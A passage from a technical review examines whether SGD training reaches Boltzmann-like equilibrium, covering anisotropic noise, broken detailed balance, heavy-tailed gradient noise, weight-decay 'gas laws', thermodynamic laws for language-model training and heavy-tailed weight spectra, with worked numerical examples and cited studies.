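| Variance of the weight | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Average energy | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| **Noise equal to curvature:** gradient variance | 1 | 10 |
| Variance of the weight | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Average energy | 0.0025 | 0.025 |

With equal noise, both directions hold an energy of 0.0025, which is T/2 at the temperature of 0.005. This is equipartition, the rule that every quadratic direction holds the same energy in equilibrium. With noise equal to curvature, the distribution is a round bell curve even though the bowl is not round, and the stiff direction holds ten times as much energy as the other. No single temperature fits, because the spread along x corresponds to T = 0.005 and the spread along y to T = 0.05.

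The case where the noise covariance equals the Hessian, the matrix that measures the loss's curvature, is the more realistic of the two. Jastrzębski and colleagues assume it when they relate the learning rate and batch size to the flatness of minima, citing earlier work that found the two matrices close in practice. Huang and Deng agree that the noise is strongest where the loss is steepest, but warn that the usual approximations behind the equality can be poor. Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, found numerically that the two matrices must be treated as separate factors, and that the simpler relation may fail outside the special case where they are equal.

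### The potential that replaces the loss

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, ask what function serves as the energy when the noise is not isotropic. They define a potential Φ = −T log p, where p is the stationary distribution and T = η/(2B). The noise variance is included in the covariance matrix, not in T. Any distribution without zeros has such a potential, so the substantive result is their theorem that Φ equals the training loss if and only if the noise covariance is a constant multiple of the identity matrix, meaning the noise is isotropic.

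Chaudhari and Soatto also prove that SGD, in its continuous approximation, steadily lowers the average of Φ, minus T times the entropy. SGD therefore minimises a free energy whose energy term is Φ. The hypothesis in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* uses the training loss as the energy term instead, which the theorem supports only for isotropic noise. Both of Chaudhari and Soatto's results assume that a unique stationary distribution exists, and that the part of the motion that Φ does not explain neither compresses nor spreads out probability.

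That leftover part, which they call j, is a force that carries the weights along contours of equal probability. It leaves the distribution unchanged but breaks detailed balance. The two-weight example is an exception to Chaudhari and Soatto's statement that j is non-zero whenever the noise is not isotropic. When the noise variances are 1 and 10, Φ is ½(x² + y²). Multiplying its slope (x, y) by the noise variances gives (x, 10y), which is the slope of the loss, so j is zero. The motions along x and y are independent and one-dimensional, so no probability circulates. Detailed balance holds, and the weights are in equilibrium with respect to Φ rather than the loss. Chaudhari and Soatto's formula for motion near a minimum gives the same result.

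Circulation appears when the noise and the curvature have different axes. Suppose the bowl is the same, but the noise has variance 10 along the diagonal x = y and 1 along the other diagonal. Most large kicks then push the weights out along x = y. The pull back is ten times stronger for y than for x, so the weights return to the x axis first and then creep along it to the centre, tracing a clockwise loop. A kick in the opposite direction along the diagonal also leads to a clockwise loop, so the loops do not cancel. Played backwards, the motion would show anticlockwise loops. The distribution is still stationary, but the average of xy settles at 0.0041, whereas a Boltzmann distribution for the loss would make it zero.

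Chaudhari and Soatto argue that SGD can circle a saddle point, a place where the loss is level but not at a minimum. Their example uses a force field with rotation built in. Such a field cannot be the gradient of any loss, so the example does not establish that a real network would do this.

More recent theory still relies on simplifying assumptions. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* obtains the Boltzmann form exp(−L/T) for networks with normalisation layers, but only by assuming isotropic noise. Huang and Deng report that theorists have found the exact stationary distribution under SGD's full noise for diagonal linear networks, which are among the simplest models with more than one layer. For realistic networks, Huang and Deng describe the end of training as a non-equilibrium steady state, in which the distribution stays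 constant but probability keeps circulating.

### Noise and motion in trained networks

Chaudhari and Soatto measured the noise covariance in three small image classifiers. Its rank, the number of directions with non-negligible noise, was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights. The variances in those directions also ranged widely, which rules out isotropic noise. The spectrum of variances hardly changed between 20% of the way through training and the end, which supports the assumption of constant noise. In the remaining 98% or more of directions, the batches add almost no noise, so the effective temperature there is close to zero.

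Other evidence suggests that even the milder assumptions fail in larger networks. *Bayesian interpretation of SGD as Ito process* (2019) cites a finding that VGG-16 and PreResNet-164, two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, often violate the assumptions about the shape of the loss and the assumptions that the noise has constant covariance and acts in every direction.

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) observed the resulting distribution most directly, in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*. They continued training a ResNet-18 classifier that was already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and followed its weights along two directions whose curvatures differed by a factor of about six. A Boltzmann distribution for the loss would be about 2.4 times wider in the flatter direction. Instead, the weights spread equally in both directions, as in the example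 with noise equal to curvature. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) gives a similar result by mathematical analysis. The distribution of weights deviates from the Boltzmann distribution, and close to an optimum it looks like that of a round quadratic bowl.

Kunin and colleagues also looked for circulation. They plotted the position of the weights along each direction against their velocity and saw noisy clockwise rotations, faster where the curvature was higher. They interpret this as broken detailed balance, but the plot is weaker evidence for that than it seems. A mass on a spring, jostled by air at a constant temperature, traces the same kind of clockwise loops, and it is in equilibrium. Reversing time also reverses the velocity, so the loops look the same. The rotation shows that SGD with momentum oscillates. A loop between the weights themselves,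 like the one between x and y, would be evidence against equilibrium.

The evidence for such loops is indirect. Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network on handwritten digits, shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, for 100,000 passes through the data, and saved the weights after every pass beyond the first 1,000. The changes in the weights from one pass to the next had slow components that purely random kicks would not produce, and the weights stayed correlated over very long times. The gradient of the full training loss shrank only about threefold. These results show that SGD was not simply jittering around a minimum, but they do not prove that it moved in loops, because a slow drift along nearly flat directions would also produce long correlations. Kunin and colleagues doubt that SGD settles into closed loops at all, because the weights oscillate at different rates along directions of different curvature,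 and a path that combines unrelated rates never returns exactly to its starting point.

### Directions in which the loss does not change

Many networks have curves in weight space along which the loss is constant. In a ReLU network, for instance, doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged. A Boltzmann distribution for the loss gives every point along such a curve the same density, but SGD does not. Ziyin (2024) explains this in *How can physics help understand deep learning?*, using a model that multiplies its input by two weights, u and w.

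Only the product uw affects the loss. Gradient descent without noise keeps u² − w² constant, so the result depends on where training started. With batch noise, the gradient for each weight has a random part proportional to the other weight. The smaller weight therefore gets larger random updates, and since random updates increase a weight's average square, the two weights end up equal in size wherever they started. Ziyin's theorem extends this to a broad class of continuous symmetries, for each of which the noise drives the weights towards a unique balanced point.

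The effect contradicts the Boltzmann picture, and no subtle measurement is needed to show this, because the loss does not determine where on the curve the weights should be. It requires only that the noise persist and that its covariance vary with the weights, contrary to the assumption of constant covariance.

### The inverse variance-flatness relation

At equilibrium, weights should vary more in flatter directions. In *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020), Feng and Tu found that the weights of trained networks instead vary less. They applied principal component analysis to weights recorded during training to find the directions of greatest variation. In each direction they measured the variance and the flatness F, which is the distance between the two points on either side of the minimum where the loss is e (about 2.718) times its minimum value. Variance fell as F rose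 across different batch sizes and learning rates. *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) gives the fitted law as variance proportional to F⁻⁴.

For a quadratic bowl, F² is inversely proportional to the curvature, so a Boltzmann distribution would have a variance proportional to F². A direction twice as flat as another would then have four times the variance, but the fitted law gives it one-sixteenth the variance. Noise with variance equal to the curvature would give the same variance in every direction. To produce the fitted law, the noise variance would have to grow as the cube of the curvature.

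Part of the effect may come from the length of the recording. The variance is measured within one stretch of training, which is too short for a weight to explore much of its range in a very flat direction. Its variance then depends on the strength of the noise and not on the width of the valley. If the noise is proportional to curvature, it is weaker in flatter directions, so the variance there appears smaller, in proportion to F⁻². This would not fully explain F⁻⁴, but the incomplete exploration is a further sign that the weights are not in equilibrium. It would also help to reconcile the relation with the equal spread that Kunin and colleagues saw in directions of high curvature, where the weights have time to settle.

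### Heavy-tailed noise

All of these results still assume that batch noise follows a bell curve. Umut Simsekli and colleagues challenged this in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) by fitting the noise with α-stable distributions, a family in which the tail index α sets how common extreme values are. The bell curve has α = 2. When α is below 2, the chance of an error larger than x falls only as x^(−α), and the variance is infinite. In every configuration they tried, the noise was far from a bell curve, and larger batches barely changed α.

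If this is right, the derivation of the temperature fails at its first assumption, because an infinite variance leaves σ² undefined. Increasing the batch size would also reduce the error less. For α = 1.5, a batch 100 times larger would shrink the typical error by a factor of 4.6 instead of 10. The motion would change from steady jitter to occasional long jumps. According to Huang and Deng, the time to escape a basin then depends mainly on its width, whereas for Langevin dynamics it depends exponentially on its depth.

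The infinite variance is hard to defend literally, because at any fixed setting of the weights a finite training set gives a finite list of gradients, and a random draw from a finite list has finite variance. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* argues that the variance stays finite throughout training and the noise approaches a bell curve as batches grow, at a rate that depends on the noise's kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are. Huang and Deng list two other explanations for the observed tails. Noise can produce them if its strength changes as the weights move, and in language models they may come from the data, since a few words are very common and most are rare.

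The dispute is therefore about how closely the noise follows a Gaussian distribution at practical batch sizes. Even a close fit would not show that training reaches a Boltzmann distribution, since Gaussian noise can still be far stronger in some directions than in others.

### Steps that are too large for the equation

The stochastic differential equation treats training as a smooth process, although real learning rates are not small. Kunin and colleagues repeat a criticism by Sho Yaida that most derivations of the equation shrink the time step to zero while keeping the learning rate finite, even though the two are the same quantity. For a quadratic bowl, the exact variance of the weight is ηc/(h(2 − ηh)), whereas the equation predicts ηc/(2h). For curvature 10 and a learning rate of 0.01, ηh is 0.1 and the prediction is off by about 5%. When ηh is 1, the true variance is twice the predicted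 one, and when it is 1.9, it is twenty times as large. At 2 no stationary distribution exists, because each gradient step carries the weight at least as far past the minimum as it was before the step.

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that full-batch gradient descent typically drives networks up to this limit, as Huang and Deng recount. The largest curvature rises during training until it reaches 2/η, or 200 for a learning rate η of 0.01, and then hovers there, a regime Cohen's group called the edge of stability. Later work traced the hovering to the cubic terms of the loss, which push the weights back towards flatter regions when the oscillation grows. A quadratic bowl has no cubic terms, so the quadratic assumption fails along with the small-step one in the sharpest directions.

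Batch noise usually keeps the largest curvature below 2/η, and lower in SGD than in full-batch descent. Finite steps still alter the loss that training effectively follows. For full-batch descent, the leading correction adds η/4 times the squared length of the gradient, which penalises steep regions. This correction does not depend on batch noise, so it persists in large batches, where only plain descent should remain according to the temperature formula.

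### Momentum, Adam and normalisation

Practical training rarely uses the plain update. It often adds momentum, which carries over a fraction m of the previous step into each new one. Mandt and colleagues show that momentum multiplies the covariance of the weights by 1/(1 − m) without changing its shape. The usual value of 0.9 therefore makes the effective temperature ten times higher but does not change how close the distribution is to Boltzmann. Kunin and colleagues tested a related prediction for the average step length. After they estimated one unknown constant from a single run, their predictions for ResNet-18 matched measurements across a range of learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values. The continuous equation is therefore accurate for some quantities even where the weights do not follow exp(−L/T).

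Adam also divides each weight's step by the recent root-mean-square size of its gradient. As a rough model, if the steps in one direction are multiplied by a fixed factor k, the average energy there becomes ηkc/4. When noise dominates the gradient, k is about 1/√c, so the energy is proportional to √c instead of c. In the example with noise variances 1 and 10, the stiff direction would then have 3.2 times as much energy as the other, instead of ten times. Dividing the steps by c would equalise the energies, which agrees with the optimal rescaling that Mandt and colleagues derive. But Adam rescales individual weights, and the axes of the bowl in a real network usually mix many weights, so even this partial correction is not guaranteed.

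Normalisation layers change how the temperature depends on the learning rate. With these layers, a network's output may depend only on the direction of its weight vector, not its length. The gradient is then perpendicular to the vector, so every step makes it longer, while weight decay shortens it. A step of a given size turns a longer vector less. Under isotropic noise, *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* finds that the lengthening and shortening balance at a temperature proportional to the square root of the learning rate times the weight decay. Doubling the learning rate then raises the temperature by 41% instead of 100%.

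### Whether runs last long enough

A stationary distribution describes training only if the weights have time to reach it. In a direction with curvature h, plain SGD with learning rate η takes roughly 1/(ηh) steps to lose the influence of its starting point. At a learning rate of 0.01, that is 100 steps for a curvature of 1 but 100,000 for a curvature of 0.001, and trained networks have many directions with curvature near zero.

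Experiments show that networks can fail to reach a stationary state even after long training. Kunin and colleagues trained five standard image classifiers for ten more passes through ImageNet after performance had levelled off. The distance of the weights from the starting point kept growing as a power of the number of steps, whereas in a stationary state it would level off. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps, about 4,100 passes through the data, with the length of the weight vector held fixed. Loss and entropy stabilised at moderate learning rates, but not at the smallest ones. In larger networks that could fit all the data, the loss kept falling at low learning rates, because batch noise fades as the loss on every example approaches zero.

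Moving between minima takes far longer than settling into one. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, calculate that the number of steps needed to leave a minimum grows exponentially with the ratio of batch size to learning rate. The formula for p_A/p_B applies only after SGD has made many such moves, so a typical run does not sample minima in those proportions. Xie and colleagues also find that SGD favours flat minima over sharp ones exponentially under realistic, curvature-dependent noise, but only polynomially under uniform noise, as in the formula's square root of determinants. According to Huang and Deng, Takashi Mori and colleagues (2022) derive a power law for the escape rate instead of an exponential, because the noise under a squared loss grows with the loss. The two theories give different escape rates, but neither supports using the Boltzmann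 formula to predict which minimum SGD will reach.

Most real runs also lower the learning rate, which amounts to cooling in the temperature formula. The weights would follow a sequence of Boltzmann distributions only if this cooling were slow enough for them to adjust. But a hundredfold cut in the learning rate makes every direction take a hundred times as many steps to settle. Steep directions can still adjust at the final learning rate, while flat ones stay close to where they were when the rate fell. Huang and Deng compare this to a liquid that cools into a glass, whose structure depends on how quickly it cooled.

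## Temperature, entropy and weight spectra measured in trained networks

The pressure, volume and temperature of a dilute gas obey a simple law, even though its molecules follow complicated paths. Trained networks could also obey simple laws in bulk, even though their weights do not follow exp(−L/T) in detail. Several groups have looked for such laws in totals and averages, such as the mean loss, the spread of the weights and the length of the weight vector. A law is stronger evidence if theorists wrote it down before the measurements and left no constants to adjust, because it could easily have failed. A curve fitted to the same data is weaker evidence, and a relation that follows from the definitions is no evidence because it could not have failed.

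### A temperature taken from loss and entropy

In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Ildus Sadrtdinov and colleagues measured a temperature instead of calculating one from the learning rate and batch size. They trained two versions of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, one with 8 channels, too few to fit every training image, and one with 64, enough to fit them all. Each run lasted 1.6 million steps at one of 28 fixed learning rates between 0.00001 and 1, with the weight vector kept at length 1.

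For each run that settled, they recorded the average training loss U and estimated the entropy S of the weights. An accurate estimate would need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of weights, so they used a substitute that links each of 1,000 snapshots of the weights to its 50 nearest neighbours and adds up the lengths of the links. In a network with many thousands of weights, the resulting estimate is nearly the number of weights times the logarithm of the typical distance between snapshots, plus a constant. It therefore measures how widely the weights spread, but contains little information about the shape of the region they cover, since 1,000 snapshots span at most 999 directions.

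They then defined the temperature at each learning rate as the slope dU/dS. They point out that this definition makes the free energy U − TS lowest at that learning rate by construction. The testable hypothesis is that such a temperature exists over a broad range of learning rates and rises with the learning rate. If so, the curve of loss against entropy must bend upwards, so that each further unit of entropy comes with a larger increase in loss.

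In the small network the curve did bend upwards, and the temperature rose smoothly. Experiments with a ResNet-18 and with CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, gave the same pattern. Sadrtdinov and colleagues used only 18 of the 28 learning rates for the small network on CIFAR-10, spanning a factor of about 56, and 11 for the large network, spanning a factor of about 5. They left out small rates at which the runs had not settled and large ones at which the weights wandered almost at random. They also smoothed both curves before taking the slope.

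A system can pass this test even if its weights don't follow a Boltzmann distribution for the loss. In the bowl with two curvatures and noise variances of 1 and 10, the average loss is proportional to the learning rate η, and the entropy is log η plus a constant. The slope dU/dS is then η times half the average noise variance, or 0.0275 at a learning rate of 0.01. The slope rises steadily with the learning rate, as the hypothesis requires, even though the two directions have different temperatures (0.005 and 0.05 at that learning rate). The experiment compares each settled distribution only with those that SGD reaches at other learning rates. Minimising the free energy over all possible distributions is a much stronger condition, and it requires isotropic noise when the energy is the training loss.

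### How batch noise vanishes at zero loss

At small learning rates the large network never reached a steady state. Its loss and entropy kept falling together, so Sadrtdinov and colleagues calculated the temperature, dU/dS, from successive stages of each run, and found that it fell steadily towards zero. They interpret this as a change of regime in which the entropy term disappears and SGD only minimises the loss, and they compare it to the sudden loss of electrical resistance in a superconductor. This temperature is harder to interpret than the slope between steady states because the network was still changing. For the convolutional network on CIFAR-100, the unsmoothed estimates were often negative.

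Batch noise depends on disagreement between training examples. Suppose a model has one weight w and two examples, with losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w − 3)². The average loss is lowest at w = 2, where the gradients of the two examples are +1 and −1. SGD with batches of one example moves the weight even when it is at the minimum, so the weight keeps fluctuating. If the losses are instead ½(w − 2)² and 1.5(w − 2)², both gradients are zero at w = 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from 2 by either 0.9 or 0.7, depending on the example drawn, so the distance shrinks to zero even though the draws are random.

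A network that can fit every training example resembles the model whose two losses share a minimum. As it approaches zero loss, the gradient on each example shrinks, and so does the variance σ² in the temperature formula ησ²/(2B). SGD noise therefore differs from a real heat bath, which keeps its temperature as the object inside it settles. At low learning rates, the weights of an overparameterised network end up at a point of zero loss rather than spread out at a fixed temperature.

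The measurements only partly agree with this account. If all the gradients vanish together, the average gradient and the gradients of individual batches should shrink in proportion. In the large network, the batch gradients shrank more slowly, roughly as the average gradient to the power 0.78. When Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained on fewer images, the exponent rose towards 1. They conclude that the network was not fully overparameterised on the complete data set. Its noise might eventually have levelled off above zero, but checking this would take an impractical number of training steps.

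### Weight decay as pressure

The same group's *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* lets the length r of the weight vector vary. Its main result matches the ideal gas law, pV = RT, where the pressure p is the strength of weight decay, λ, and the volume V is r²/2. Stronger decay shortens the weight vector, just as higher pressure reduces the volume of a gas. The temperature T is ησ²/(2r²), where σ² is the average noise variance per direction for a weight vector of length 1. The constant R is (d − 1)/2 for a network with d weights.

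The law follows from a short calculation. In a fully scale-invariant network, one whose output depends only on the direction of the weight vector, the gradient is perpendicular to that vector. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step with gradient g adds η²|g|² to r². Weight decay removes about 2ηλr². If noise makes up most of the gradient, |g|² is about (d − 1)σ²/r². Once the length has settled, the gain and the loss are equal:

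2ηλr² = η²(d − 1)σ²/r²

Dividing both sides by 4η gives

λ × r²/2 = (d − 1)/2 × ησ²/(2r²)

which is pV = RT. An ideal gas obeys its law because its molecules do not interact. The weights of a network interact strongly, and the formula holds anyway, because it only states that two changes in length cancel. It does make a prediction that experiments can check. If σ² is constant, r is proportional to the fourth root of η/λ, so doubling the weight decay should shorten the weight vector by 16%.

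The group set four tests: the length of the weight vector, a relation between entropy and the training settings, the minimisation of a free energy that includes pV, and constant entropy along an adiabatic path, on which the system exchanges no heat. A simulation with three weights and isotropic noise passed all four. In a real network the noise is not isotropic, so the energy is the potential Φ that Chaudhari and Soatto defined, rather than the training loss. Nobody has a formula for Φ in such a network, so the group could not run the free-energy and adiabatic tests, which require the average energy.

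They ran the remaining two on a ResNet-18 narrowed to only 43,692 weights, training it on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The length of the weight vector closely matched the formula, except at the largest settings, where finite steps made it longer. This agreement required measuring the noise separately for each combination, because σ² changed with the product ηλ. The temperature did not always rise with the learning rate. At a weight decay of 0.1, it fell as the learning rate went from 0.1 to about 0.3, and then rose again.

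The entropy relation comes from a standard piece of thermodynamics known as a Maxwell relation, which links the rates at which different quantities change. For a network trained at a fixed learning rate it is

∂S/∂(log η) − ∂S/∂(log λ) = (d − 1)/2

The left side compares how fast the entropy rises with the learning rate and with weight decay. Because the entropy estimates were noisy, the group fitted a quadratic surface to them and used its slopes. The two sides agreed within about 3% for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Agreement was weaker for other combinations of network and data, especially when the group fixed the ordinary learning rate rather than the effective learning rate, η/r².

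| Network and data | Largest error, fixed learning rate | Largest error, fixed effective rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 17.6% | 6.5% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 4.0% |

The two largest errors occurred near the edges of the range of settings, and the average errors in those cases were 6.1% and 12.3%. The group also trained a more ordinary ResNet-18, in which 1,600 of the 176,152 weights were not scale-invariant. For this network, the formula underestimated the length of the weight vector, but the entropy relation held to within 8.6%.

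Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, proves that the 3% agreement is not strong support for the thermodynamic description, even though the group wrote the relation down before measuring it and no constant in it is adjustable. Suppose someone doubles every weight of a scale-invariant network, multiplies the learning rate by 4 and divides the weight decay by 4. The gradient halves, because the output depends only on the direction of the weights, and with the larger learning rate each gradient step becomes twice as long. The fraction that weight decay removes at each step, ηλ, stays the same. The new run therefore follows exactly the same path at twice the size. Its distribution has the same shape spread over a sphere of twice the radius, which raises the entropy by (d − 1) log 2.

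This change raises log η by 2 log 2 and lowers log λ by the same amount. Dividing the rise in entropy by 2 log 2 gives (d − 1)/2, which is the Maxwell relation. The argument does not use temperature, equilibrium or the shape of the noise. It also does not require the noise to be constant, so the remaining errors in the table must come mainly from the entropy estimates, the smoothing and runs that had not fully settled. A successful test shows that the estimates work and that the network has the symmetry it was designed to have.

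Itin also proves that an extended form of the balance between growth and weight decay holds exactly for each scale-invariant group of weights. This balance can hold even while probability circulates steadily. To test whether training has a direction in time, Itin uses a quantity based on the change in the loss's curvature between two consecutive settings of the weights. Reversing their order changes its sign, so its average must be zero if training is statistically the same forwards and backwards. Itin measured an asymmetry in time in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This is more direct evidence against detailed balance than oscillations of single weights, but a network that is still drifting would also show an asymmetry, and Itin measured over limited stretches of training without assuming that every run had settled.

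### Thermodynamic laws for a language model

Language models rarely fit all their training data, so their batch noise persists. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, describe their training with a model of two weights:

loss = c(y) + ½a(y)x²

The landscape resembles a steep valley. The weight y moves slowly along the floor, where c(y) gradually falls, while x bounces quickly between the walls, whose curvature is a(y). Under plain SGD, the bouncing adds an average loss of η/4 times the noise variance, whatever the curvature. This is equipartition, as in the bowl with equal noise in both directions.

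Liu and colleagues match several laws of thermodynamics to this model. Their first law divides the loss into a slow part, c(y), and a fast part, which they call thermal. Their second law is that, after a cut in the learning rate, the thermal loss decays towards the level for the new rate but does not fall below it. These statements follow from how they define the two parts and from the arithmetic of a noisy quadratic valley, so evidence about language models has to come from measurements.

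GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, was trained on web text for 10,000 steps with Adam. The learning rate rose for 2,000 steps, stayed at 0.0006 for 7,000, and fell over the last 1,000 to a final value, η, that varied between runs. For the higher values of η, the loss on held-out text followed the straight line 3.145 + 110η. The theoretical model predicted a straight line, but both constants come from the data. At η = 0.0006 the thermal part of the loss, 110η, is 0.066, or about 2% of the total.

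From the slope, they estimated that the network has about 5 million steep directions, or 4% of its weights. The calculation replaces Adam with a simpler optimiser that moves every weight by the same amount at each step. It also assumes that the model is right, so the estimate does not test the model. The bowl with unequal noise also produces a straight line, so the line does not establish equipartition.

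The loss was lowest at a final learning rate near 0.00005 and rose again at lower rates. Liu and colleagues attribute this rise to cooling too quickly for the weights to settle along the valley directions, since a lower learning rate also slows settling. In their model, the fastest way to cool is to halve the learning rate at once and then lower it roughly in proportion to 1/t. This schedule gave the lowest loss on an artificial bowl with 10,000 weights of equal curvature. With curvatures between 0.01 and 100, the weights needed more time to settle along the flattest directions than the schedule allowed.

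The bouncing also affects the motion along the river. The same fluctuations in x raise the loss more in a narrower stretch, so on average the noise pushes y towards wider stretches. Physicists call this an entropic force, because a wider stretch leaves room for more positions. If it were strong, it could stop a network from descending a river that narrows. To test for this force, Liu and colleagues compared runs whose learning rates, summed over all steps, gave the same total, for example 2,000 steps at 0.0006 and 1,000 steps at 0.0012. They then brought all the runs to the same final rate. Without an entropic force, such runs should reach nearly the same loss. They did, although runs with smaller learning rates ended with slightly lower losses. The force therefore appears weak, at least in the early stage of training that they were able to study.

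More recent theory concentrates on irreversibility. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) calculates the entropy that a noisy training step produces. In the limit of weak noise, this gives an effective driving potential of η/4 times a squared length, the same form as the correction that finite steps add to the loss in full-batch descent. Huang and Deng compare training to Landauer's principle, which sets the least heat that erasing information must release. By analogy, a similar lower limit would apply to extracting features from data and discarding noise. They add that nobody has made this analogy quantitative for practical training.

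### Power laws in the weights of published models

Measuring loss and entropy requires repeated training runs. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney instead examine the weights of trained networks, which also works for published models whose training data are secret. From a layer's weight matrix W, with N rows and M columns, they compute the matrix X = WᵀW/N and its M eigenvalues, each of which measures how strongly the layer amplifies signals in one direction. If the entries of a large matrix are independent random numbers of variance 1, the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which has sharp edges. For a matrix with four times as many rows as columns, the edges are at 0.25 and 2.25.

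In well-trained networks many eigenvalues lie far above such a range. Martin and Mahoney fit the upper part of the distribution with a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues near λ falls as λ^(−α), where λ is an eigenvalue, not weight decay. Raising a threshold tenfold leaves a tenth as many eigenvalues above it if α = 2, and a thousandth as many if α = 4. A small α therefore means a heavy tail, with a few directions much stronger than the rest. These heavy tails in the weights are distinct from those in batch noise.

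In 2021, Martin, Mahoney and a colleague reported that measures built from α predict the quality of published image classifiers without any training or test data. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) write in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* that these predictions were strong for comparisons within a group. Later studies extended the approach to language models. Martin and Hinrichs (2025) report in *SETOL* that the total evidence covers thousands of pretrained models and tens of thousands of layers. In large, well-trained networks, fitted α is between 2 and 6 for 80–90% of layers, and it is rarely below 2 in the best published models.

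The fitted power law depends on where the tail is assumed to start. The standard procedure tries many starting points and keeps the one whose power law is closest to the data. Martin and Hinrichs show a layer of VGG19, an image classifier, for which two starting points are almost equally good but give different fits. They also mention a study that found no power laws in trained weights, and suggest that it did not estimate the exponent and the start of the tail together. A power law that breaks off at large eigenvalues sometimes fits better than a pure one. No theorem gives the correct distribution for a trained matrix, so there is no way to settle such cases independently of the fitting procedure.

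The meaning of a given exponent is also unsettled. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), researchers now take an α between 2 and 4 as a sign of good training, below 2 as overfitting, and above 4 as a nearly random, under-trained layer. Yet Martin and Hinrichs place every layer with an α between 2 and 6 in a single heavy-tailed class.

Some evidence comes from tasks on which researchers can follow generalisation closely. *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026) tracked α in a network learning modular addition. After the network had fitted its training data, α fell towards 2 as the optimiser shrank the weights. Because the optimiser shrank them by design, the experiment cannot separate the effect of α from the effect of weight size. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) uses α to detect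 when a network that has learned to generalise loses that ability late in training. It combines α with a count of "correlation traps", anomalously large eigenvalues that indicate a fault in a layer.

### Explanations of the heavy tails

Martin and Mahoney originally explained the exponents by analogy with random matrices that have heavy-tailed entries, whose eigenvalues also follow a power law. If the chance of an entry larger than x falls as x^(−μ), then for an infinitely large matrix α = μ/2 + 1. An α of 2 corresponds to μ = 2, below which the entries have infinite variance. But the entries of trained matrices do not have such tails. Martin and Hinrichs report that a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall exponentially, almost always fits them well. They attribute the power law to correlations between the entries, which the layer has learned from the data. If so, the random-matrix analogy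 describes the observed exponent but does not explain how it arose.

SETOL, short for semi-empirical theory of learning, is their attempt at a derivation. It treats each layer of a trained network as the teacher in a teacher–student problem, with matrices in place of the perceptron's vectors, and defines the layer's quality by its expected accuracy on new data. The calculation uses an annealed approximation, which averages Z instead of log Z. The same approximation misplaces the sudden drop in error in the binary perceptron. The theory is semi-empirical because it takes the measured eigenvalues as input. It explains why a quality measure should depend on α, but it does not predict the α that a given network will reach on given data.

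SETOL did produce a new condition. According to Martin and Hinrichs, the eigenvalues in the tail of an ideal layer should multiply to 1, as 4, 1 and 0.25 do. This is equivalent to one step of the renormalisation group, a method physicists use to remove small-scale detail from a system while preserving its large-scale behaviour. In a three-layer network they trained as a test, layers met the condition at about the point where α reached 2, and they report a similar match in large published models. When they pushed α below 2 in the small network, it performed worse and showed signs of hysteresis, meaning that its state depended on its history.

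This is better evidence than the original correlations, because Martin and Hinrichs derived the product rule from the theory and α = 2 was already known from observation. But the rule leaves some freedom, because the product depends on where the tail starts and how the analyst scales the matrix. Doubling every weight, for example, multiplies every eigenvalue by 4. Most layers of successful networks also have exponents above the theory's ideal value of 2, and these can be as high as 6.

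Wilson and colleagues, who include Mahoney, write that the heavy-tail measures lacked a rigorous statistical justification, and they propose a Bayesian one. Their starting point is the free energy −log Z of the posterior, as in Watanabe's theory, but they calculate it for the last layer only. If the network fits its training data exactly and the last layer uses the smallest weights that do so, the terms that involve the data are the same for all networks trained on the same data set. The remainder depends only on the eigenvalues of WᵀW. With the best choice of prior it is a constant plus

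½ log (arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues)

For eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 1 this term is zero. For 4, 1 and 0.25 the arithmetic and geometric means are 1.75 and 1, and the term is 0.28. A lower free energy indicates a better model, so this formula on its own favours equal eigenvalues over a heavy tail. To study the effect of the tail, Wilson and colleagues use a family of random matrices that, like the weights of trained networks, have heavy-tailed eigenvalues without heavy-tailed entries. Within this family the free energy is lowest when the heaviness of the tail is intermediate.

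Their measure tracked test accuracy across published image classifiers and two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen3.5. It also tracked the test error of large networks during training. Unlike the learning coefficient, it requires no training data. But the derivation assumes a network that fits every training example, and Wilson and colleagues note that large language models often do not. The theory therefore does not yet cover the correlation observed in those models.

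## Experiments that compare training with random sampling of weights

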